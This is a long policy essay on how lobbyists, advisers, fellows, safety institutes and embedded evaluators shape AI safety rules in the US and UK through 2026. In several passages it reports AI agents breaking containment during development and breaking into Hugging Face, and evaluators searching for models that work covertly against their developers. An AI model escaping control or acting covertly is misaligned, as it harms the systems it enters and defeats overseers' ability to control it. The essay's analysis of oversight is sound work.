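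A single number can sometimes work for engineers, lawyers and legislators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Engineers can estimate the figure before training begins, lawyers can tell whether their client is covered, and legislators can say that small firms are exempt. But the number measures computing power rather than danger. Buterin made a similar complaint about the $100 million threshold in California's SB 1047 after DeepSeek trained a leading model for far less.

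The kind of rule a proposal contains can matter as much as its wording. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, once called mandatory licences for the most advanced AI "the wrong path", according to a news report quoted in the forum post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. In July 2026 he co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A translator who knew that his objection was to licences could have proposed audits to him sooner.

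### How regulators obtain expertise

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, compares five ways for regulators to learn from outsiders.

| Route | What the regulator gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision with relaxed rules | Hands-on experience of new technology | Expensive to run, and may favour the companies taking part |
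| Secondment of outside staff | People with real expertise | They may favour a past or future employer |
| Advisory council | Quick, cheap advice from several disciplines | Industry may dominate it, or government may ignore it |
| Public consultation | Evidence from anyone who wants to give it | Companies can afford much more detailed submissions |
| Partnership with companies and universities | A lasting working relationship | Regulators may come to see industry as their own side |

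Advisory councils can go badly wrong, as the European Union's expert group on AI ethics did. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and the group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry members called a "positive vision".

Von Knebel distinguishes three forms of capture. The first works through money and jobs. The second is cultural, when regulators defer to impressive people or come to think of them as friends. The third works through information, when a company overwhelms a regulator with detail or hands over only the evidence that suits it. An honest official with no shares and no job offer can still be captured in this third way if nobody in the office can check what the company says.

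He therefore mainly recommends that governments pay for their own experts and use several of the five routes at once. Otherwise, governments quickly lose the expertise they borrow. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the head of policy for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was planning to leave, which would take more technical expertise out of an administration already short of it.

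### Outsiders who join the government

Matt Clifford is a founder who became an official. Governments have long had ways to communicate with each other, but he told TIME in 2024 that they had no such channels with OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies. In 2023 he helped design the British task force that became the AI Safety Institute, and he led the negotiations at the AI Safety Summit. He seems to be a policy entrepreneur, since he had a design ready, modelled on Britain's vaccine task force, when ministers were looking for one.

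The main weakness of this role is that the access depends on one person and may end when they leave. Clifford also held several jobs whose aims could conflict. By 2024 he was vice-chair of the safety institute's advisory board, chair of ARIA, the state agency for ambitious research, and leader of the new Labour government's work on using AI for economic growth. That work led to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and he stepped down as the prime minister's AI adviser that summer. His incubator, Entrepreneur First, backs startups that could gain from the growth the government wanted. None of this shows that he gave bad advice, but someone who promotes an industry and helps oversee its risks will eventually have to prioritise one over the other.

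Reich, a political philosopher with no technical training, came from Stanford, where he had spent years teaching alongside a computer scientist. Collins and Evans think people acquire interactional expertise in much this way. He worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change". An unusual American law lets a university or foundation pay someone to work as a full federal employee, and Reich joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing.

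He wanted to use the institute to push AI developers towards professional standards like those of doctors and lawyers, an idea that an engineer might not have had. He considered AI an immature discipline in which each company invents its own safety tests. But he was on sabbatical, and left after nine months to use the rest of it on his own projects before returning to teaching. Von Knebel suggests making knowledge transfer an explicit aim of such loans, so that permanent staff can carry on the work.

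Placed fellows are also paid from outside government, but their funders have attracted far more suspicion than Stanford did. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows give overstretched offices someone with time to read the technical material. Critics feared that these fellows would prioritize the risk of extinction over other harms, which would help leading AI companies with ties to the funder.

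The forum post that quotes Obernolte replies that reporters treat lobbying by industry as normal and philanthropy as sinister. That complaint is fair, but a legislator knows whom a lobbyist represents, whereas a fellow works in the office and looks like any other member of staff. A fellow who sincerely holds the funder's views and receives no instructions could still become what Pielke calls a stealth advocate if colleagues don't know who pays the fellow's salary.

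### The adviser who leaves and the company's policy chief

Dean Ball worked at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, from 2022 to 2024, in a job unrelated to AI. He formed his opinions about AI on walks around the campus. He joined the White House science office in April 2025, helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, and left that August. By March 2026 he had publicly opposed some of the government's actions against AI companies, a decision he calls tough.

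A former official can explain to companies how a government reaches decisions, and can say in public what serving officials can't. Ball is open about his optimism, so readers can allow for it. He is useful to people who worry about AI because he doesn't share their fears. An official who dismisses campaigners might listen to him on a narrower question. But he has no vote, budget or legal powers, and depends on officials continuing to read him. Someone in his position may be tempted to keep criticism mild in the hope of another government job, though Ball's recent conduct suggests he has resisted this.

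Jack Clark, who learned to talk to engineers as a technology journalist, led policy at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. A company's policy chief can tell officials about a capability months before the public sees it, and can ask the company's engineers which rules they think they could follow. In 2023 Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what results it wants and licenses private firms to make sure AI companies achieve them. Few officials could have developed that idea alone, since it depends on knowing how quickly the technology makes written rules outdated.

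But officials can't easily separate an employee's knowledge from the company's interests. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, its highest figure so far. Another edition reports that the Democratic arm of an Anthropic-backed group launched a $450,000 advertising campaign for Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored an AI safety bill. Anthropic may well be right about the bill, but a legislator who hears from its policy team will know that the company also backs a group that pays for political advertisements.

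### State institutes and outside evaluators

Reich thinks AI companies readily agreed to let the US institute test their models because they could then say that someone else had checked their work, and because outside tests might reduce their legal liability if something went wrong. The institute concentrated on dangers to national security, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which both parties care about. It also tried to turn testing into a science, with methods other researchers could repeat.

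An institute like this can see models before release and, unlike a company, has no product to sell. However, it needed companies' consent for access and politicians' support to survive. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied the president in May 2026 against signing an order that would have set up a government testing regime. The Office of Technology Assessment is a warning for anyone designing such a body, because it did good work for both parties and still lost its funding.

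A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or inspects its safety work. For example, when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it was able to examine the agents' messages in detail and publish conclusions that were embarrassing for OpenAI. Readers had more reason to believe those conclusions than if OpenAI had investigated alone. But an evaluator without legal powers sees only what the developer allows, and a developer that can choose its evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one.

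Another risk is that the licensed AI evaluators Clark and Hadfield suggest could lobby for protection from competitors. Von Knebel recalls that Moody's, S&P and Fitch lobbied for an official designation that kept competitors out of credit rating. The few agencies left then contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

The Health Effects Institute is a better model for paying evaluators. Companies and the government could each provide half the money, an independent board could assign an evaluator to each model, and the evaluator could publish the developer's objections alongside its findings. The board would have to plan for rising costs, because testing AI on a fixed budget would get harder with every generation of models. The institute's original agreement made no provision for increases, and its budget stayed at around $6 million for two decades.

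### The firm that officials call first

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Some speak for a whole industry, such as Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association and argues for one national standard in place of differing state laws. He told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules could be especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a real problem, and legislators might not have noticed it without him. His association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035, but this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt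 AI. An office without an economist could easily repeat the estimate as fact, which is how capture through information begins.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has unusually direct access to officials through its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune. He worked on Capitol Hill for more than a decade, most recently as deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Collin McCune*. He understands how Congress works, which few AI engineers do.

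Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (10 February 2026) reports that the firm, also known as a16z, is "regularly the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides who are considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans. Bloomberg attributes this much-repeated claim to unnamed current and former aides. The claim covers only Republicans, and it doesn't show that the firm gets the final say.

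The claim that McCune can in practice veto AI proposals, which the White House denies, is weaker because it comes from one unnamed former official. Even if the firm could stop most proposals inside the White House, it would still need votes in Congress to pass one of its own. *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), a republished and apparently translated version of the Bloomberg report, describes an attempt in late 2025 to use a defence bill to block state AI safety laws. According to a senior Republican aide, McCune was the first person outside government to get a call about the plan. McCune helped coordinate the effort with Sacks and congressional leaders, but it failed. Trump then signed an executive order against such laws, and a16z reportedly helped to draft the order.

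Officials may call because they value McCune's advice, fear the firm's money, or already know its people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the donors who put $50 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation. According to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, Sriram Krishnan was a partner at a16z before he became senior White House adviser on AI, a post he held until June 2026. Spider's Web adds that Andreessen sits on the president's science and technology council, a Pentagon advisory body and, since July, a Federal Reserve working group.

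a16z defends its position by arguing that large companies can hire lawyers and absorb compromises, while very small startups can't. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that the firm rejected new federal rules on AI development even when Microsoft and Amazon were willing to negotiate. Critics reply that a16z also owns stakes in OpenAI and Meta. Bores says he asked the firm, because it knows startups, for technical advice on how his bill should define a small developer. By his account, it answered as an advocate, suggesting a revenue limit so high that practically no company on earth would have exceeded it.

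This access is now less valuable in Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Republican aides will no longer control the committees from January. The firm had prepared for this by courting moderate Democrats, and it still has friends in the White House. The case shows that someone with the fluency, contacts and persistence of an ideal intermediary can use them all to prevent safety rules.

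### Disclosure, divestment, cooling-off periods and public money

Disclosure is a suitable remedy for the influence of lobbyists and placed fellows, which depends partly on who knows about it. Von Knebel recommends that regulators publish a record of every substantive meeting with the companies they oversee, including the topics. Peru's telecoms and energy regulators go further and list each outside comment on a draft rule, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. A similar list for an AI bill would show legislators which clauses came from a16z or ControlAI. But it wouldn't necessarily reduce anyone's influence, since a16z's aims are already well known in Washington and officials still call the firm.

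The most direct remedy for conflicts of interest among founders and investors who enter government is divestment, selling any investments their decisions could affect. This is harder for venture capitalists than for holders of ordinary shares, because stakes in private startups have few buyers and a partner who leaves a fund may still be owed part of its later profits. A strict rule might also keep out people like Clifford, whose years of investing in the industry have given them useful contacts. A compromise is to let them advise on general strategy but exclude them from decisions about companies they hold stakes in. Even full divestment does little about cultural capture, because they would keep the same friends and beliefs.

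A cooling-off period stops officials from going straight to work for companies they used to oversee. Von Knebel suggests at least two years. The evidence on whether officials need one is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to be good at the job. Others find that commissioners who later join the industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office. AI also changes quickly, so an engineer whose knowledge would be out of date after two years may refuse the government job. Paying people during the gap would help. The rule doesn't cover moves from industry into government, such as Krishnan's from a16z to the White House, and it would serve no purpose for Reich, who went back to teaching.

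Public funding is best for testing institutes and evaluators, because a body that depends on the industry's fees has a reason to please it. American drug companies pay for much of the government's review of their products. Von Knebel notes that this dependence has coincided with faster approvals, but also with more drugs being withdrawn for safety reasons. Public money can also help outsiders. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups to prepare evidence for its hearings, and an AI regulator could do the same for people who can't afford a lobbyist.

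An institute funded by taxpayers depends on politicians. A government that wants fast growth can cut the budget of an institute that keeps finding problems, or appoint a director who looks for fewer. Multi-year funding and a board chosen by both parties would make that harder, but they would also make it harder for a later government to close an institute that had become too friendly with the companies it tests.

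## Whether intermediaries change which safety measures are adopted

Andreessen Horowitz has had some success keeping safety rules from being written. People who want more testing or stricter rules also know officials and company heads, but it is harder to tell whether their access changes what anyone does. This is partly because "adopted" can describe anything from a promise on social media to a rule that a company obeys even while a rival overtakes it.

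### Four steps of adoption

Take the proposal that AI developers let a government institute test their most powerful models before release. It can pass through four steps:

1. **Announced.** A company or government says publicly that it will do this.
2. **Written into rules.** The promise appears in a law, a contract or a company policy, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company has broken it.
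3. **Carried out.** Testers receive the model, with enough time and access to find problems.
4. **Kept when costly.** The company waits for the results even when a competitor is about to release first, and acts on results it dislikes.

A safety measure can fail even when each step towards adopting it is fairly likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose a company has an 80% chance of announcing a measure, then a 50% chance of writing it down, a 70% chance of carrying it out and a 50% chance of keeping it when under pressure. The chance that it does all four is 14%. An intermediary who makes the announcement certain raises that to 17.5%, while one who adds the same 20 percentage points to the last step raises it to 19.6%. The same percentage-point increase always helps most at the least likely step, which is rarely the announcement.

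### What would show that an intermediary mattered

Timing can rule out some claims of credit, since an intermediary can't have caused a commitment that a company made before the intermediary arrived. Documents are better evidence than timing. If a company's policy repeats an evaluator's wording or thanks the evaluator by name, someone at the company probably considered the evaluator's advice.

The evidence doesn't settle what would have happened without an intermediary. Ministers and chief executives often call in advisers who favour what they already want to do. If a company had a 70% chance of accepting outside testing anyway, an intermediary who raised the chance to 90% deserves credit for 20 percentage points, though they may be tempted to claim all 90. Incidents and public opinion make an intermediary's effect harder to isolate, because they can push companies and governments towards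 the same measure in the same weeks.

### Britain's taskforce

According to TIME, Matt Clifford helped design Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in the spring of 2023, and in June several developers agreed to give it priority access to their models for safety testing. At the AI Safety Summit in November, nine companies agreed to let government institutes test models before release. The United States, Singapore and Japan later copied the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute.

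The timing suggests that Clifford made a difference, and having an adviser whose calls the chief executives would answer probably saved months. But TIME's profile is short and admiring, and it doesn't describe who persuaded whom. The companies also had their own reasons to agree. One, which Rob Reich noticed in America, was that they could then say someone else had checked their work.

Outside testing also began before the taskforce. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Those tests were limited. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the testers saying that to judge GPT-4's dangerous abilities reliably, they would need to examine the final version and do their own fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities a model doesn't normally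 show. METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, and wanted formal agreements that guaranteed access. So in early 2023 the companies lacked a tester with a government behind it, and Clifford and his colleagues probably supplied one.

There is some evidence that companies kept their promises. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said the outside bodies it had worked with included the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't specify which assessor received which version or for how long. A company could also share a model, learn that it had done badly and release it anyway without breaking the promise that TIME describes.

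### Companies' own safety policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company names the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to build or release without particular safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and, in its announcement, credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The announcement is good documentary evidence that an outside evaluator shaped a safety measure. But Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, so they might well have written something similar without help.

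Governments then helped spread the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their policies in the month of the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline led them to write policies they might otherwise have put off. OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, before the deadline was set.

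Companies have kept some of these promises more easily than others. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, from spring 2025, reports that Anthropic had set up the executive risk council and in-house security team it had promised. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter "level 3" protections because its tests suggested the model might help novices build biological weapons.

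In 2023 Anthropic promised to define safety level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out gave only general thresholds for level 4, without the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but had not mentioned it in its main list of revisions.

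In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic gave up its most burdensome promise and kept less demanding ones because a pause could make a company fall behind its competitors, while a risk council only adds salaries.

Anthropic can defend the change with the usual argument that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would move ahead. A critic can reply that the company always knew it might have to pause alone, and that a promise is of little use if the company can delete it when it starts to matter. On either view, the pledge did not last to the fourth step. METR could give Anthropic the idea for the policy but had no power to enforce it.

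### An accord without a change of belief

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Trump still did not share the companies' fears. He had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax that month, and iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from December, describes him as still unworried and insisting that nobody can put the brakes on AI. The accord is therefore a fairly good test of whether an official will adopt a safety measure without believing in the danger.

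*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord in which each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement. Large listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, which probably made the accord easy for businesspeople, including Trump, to accept.

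Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

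*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, citing a person familiar with the matter. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (NDTV, 2026) retells the story. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, and they talked about their concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then discussed a set of shared principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives, while Huang helped recruit their companies. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

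If this account is right, the most effective intermediary of the autumn was a company head who had publicly attacked predictions of AI doom two months earlier, and he didn't need to change the president's mind. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An official who thought the danger imaginary could sign this without giving anything up. The accord is good evidence that officials can announce a safety measure without changing their beliefs, but it provides little evidence about measures that would slow a company down.

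The companies' promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" suggests another cause, because it is oddly specific beside the general language about cybersecurity and chemical threats. It is unlikely that anyone would have written it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The incident probably helped to get the subject discussed, and Zuckerberg's draft made self-policing the response.

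The accord has since become a little more definite. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

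The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. For example, someone harmed by an AI system might argue in court that its developer had no outside auditor when all its main competitors did. The accord could thus gain some legal weight without a vote in Congress.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

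Amodei and Altman made their promises 17 days before the accord, so the accord can't have caused them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to be inside the companies. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. A dangerous model may do harm much earlier, while the company uses it internally. The risk also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't judge from the model alone. Apollo stands to gain from more work of this kind, and OpenAI later hired it to do some, but the paper's main example is convincing. Testing before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents got out during development.

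Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic, as described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with the Apollo team at OpenAI, as described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

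| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records that bear on whether models work covertly against their developers |
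| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge them in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like ordinary contract work. He is more impressed by METR's task, which is to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed.

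Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because none of the four evaluators gets the same access as an employee. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention what Altman promised on 12 September. If he is right, the accord may have weakened a measure that was already under way, by giving OpenAI an easier promise to meet. But OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so its evaluators may get more access later.

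The negotiations at Anthropic are better evidence of what an intermediary can achieve. In the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. On 14 October METR published the terms it wanted, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. A day later Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. A person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more flexible, so METR's public proposal can't fully explain the change, and the press coverage may have helped. But Anthropic gave up most of the control it had wanted while negotiating with METR, which suggests that METR influenced the outcome.

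Less trusted evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on that level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Companies also still choose their evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. The right to publish a worrying result doesn't let evaluators delay a model, so the fourth step still depends on the company, as it did with Anthropic's pledge to pause.

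### Bills that companies help to shape

A law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy, so companies have a strong reason to help draft it. Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with outside checks on AI. SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, much like the regulatory markets that Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed. The original version would also have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would restrict their conflicts of interest.

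The legal defence in SB 813 could give developers a reason to accept inspections they might otherwise refuse, and private certifiers could update their standards faster than legislators can. But by making certificates valuable, the defence could also lead developers to look for the most lenient certifier, and an injured person might then have no one to sue. The rules on auditors in AB 1405 address part of that problem.

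Anthropic has supported a stricter law before. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic backed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. The company said that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing before the federal government acted.

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.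 Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so.

The draft bill would also require developers to have safety frameworks, report publicly on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine each developer regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. In return, the bill would override state rules on the same subjects. Anthropic based the bill on the June framework, which covered only the largest developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) defines these as developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion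 a year on AI research.

The FRONTIER Act is the obvious comparison for Anthropic's draft bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* names the Act's sponsors as Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who once opposed licences for advanced AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compared the two bills in comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The last row of the table is Mowshowitz's own assessment.

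| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power to write further rules | Almost none | Very strong |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Weaker | Stronger |
| Auditors | Work continuously, with better access to information | Weaker on both points |
| Override of state laws | Stronger | Weaker |

Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had offered. He could see why someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the government's power, because a president who disliked a company could abuse it. Anthropic has reason to think about this, since the Pentagon banned it in February 2026 and export controls forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. A bill with narrow powers might also pass Congress, which has never passed a federal AI safety law.

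Others thought the draft would leave people less safe. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, objected that officials would have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model themselves. The New York politician Alex Bores said the draft was weaker in places than existing state laws. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should override state law only with a regime at least as strong as the best measures in its own framework, and Bores argued that the draft did not meet that standard. Bullock found it strange that auditors would need no government licence, since they might then compete to offer the least troublesome audits.

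Mowshowitz relied on these critics when he called the draft unacceptable before reading it. His *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length the company's fullest reply, in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, concedes some of the critics' points. Cimino wrote that the company would narrow the override of state law and make clear that states could regulate evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the role of the courts, but accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

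According to Cimino, the draft would require developers to report any model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far when he argues that the break-in wouldn't have triggered anything under the draft because it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. But the government would probably have had no power under the draft to stop the model afterwards, unless it could show that something much worse was imminent.

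It is also unclear whether the government could repeat what it did in June. Cimino says the draft would not affect export controls or other national security powers, but Politico found language forbidding any other agency to suspend a model. Lawmakers need to resolve this to judge how much power the bill would take away.

Anthropic's draft has not yet reached the first step. It was a private proposal, and it competes with the FRONTIER Act and a Senate bill from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. The leak probably hurt the draft's chances, though Mowshowitz thought Amodei's later response was better than the company's first explanations. So far, critics have mainly led Anthropic to change its wording.

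### Change beliefs, or serve goals officials already have

People who want stronger safety measures disagree about where to put their effort. Some campaigners think political will is what's most lacking. They argue that researchers already know of cheap measures that companies and governments don't use, so persuading the people in charge that the danger is real is more urgent than doing more research. They expect a single meeting to achieve little, and they doubt that even a serious incident will persuade officials who have never heard the argument, because those officials won't understand its significance. ControlAI takes this approach in its briefings of British parliamentarians.

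Jess Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, described an alternative in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* (November 2025). She had watched governments lose interest between the British summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of 2025, where Vance announced that he was not there to talk about AI safety. She suggests taking officials' interest as fixed and offering them measures that reduce AI risk while also serving another of their goals. For example, faster vaccine development appeals to a government that wants innovation, and it also protects people against engineered diseases. A testing institute helps a government follow a technology it hopes to profit from. Preparing for a large cyberattack is worthwhile regardless of officials' views on extinction risk.

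Whittlestone insists that the second goal must be genuine, and she would reject safety policies justified by a false pretext. This rule is practical as well as honest, because an official who discovers that a vaccine programme was really about superintelligence will trust its advocates less next time. Pielke would expect any stealth advocate to lose trust in this way.

The accord supports her approach, at least for the first step. Trump wanted American companies to press ahead and Zuckerberg wanted to avoid regulation, yet they agreed on audits. The American testing institute is a better example, because it does real work and its focus on national security suited even a government that had stopped talking about AI safety. The weakness of the approach is that leaders' existing goals limit which measures they will accept. A president who wants AI companies to move as fast as possible will accept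 an auditor only if the auditor cannot stop them.

Anthropic's record shows that leaders' belief in AI risk isn't enough to secure safety measures. Its leaders worry about AI more than those of most companies, yet they removed the pledge to pause and proposed a high bar for government intervention. They still believed in the danger, but they didn't want to lose to their competitors, and they may not have trusted this government with a stronger power to intervene. Campaigners therefore gain less by persuading a chief executive than by persuading enough legislators to bind every company, since a rule that applies to all of them removes the competitive reason to break it. Those legislators would still have to decide how much power to give a president.

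### Incidents and voters as rival causes

Many of the changes in 2026 that might be credited to persuasion could equally have been caused by the incidents. Cimino lists two changes that Anthropic made to its proposal after the summer: a court could halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and developers would have to report models that break out. Mowshowitz, who dislikes the draft, considers the first a big improvement and says it would have been a complete non-starter before the Hugging Face break-in. Campaigners had made the argument for years before that single incident made it respectable. Their work may still be the reason anyone knew which rule to ask for.

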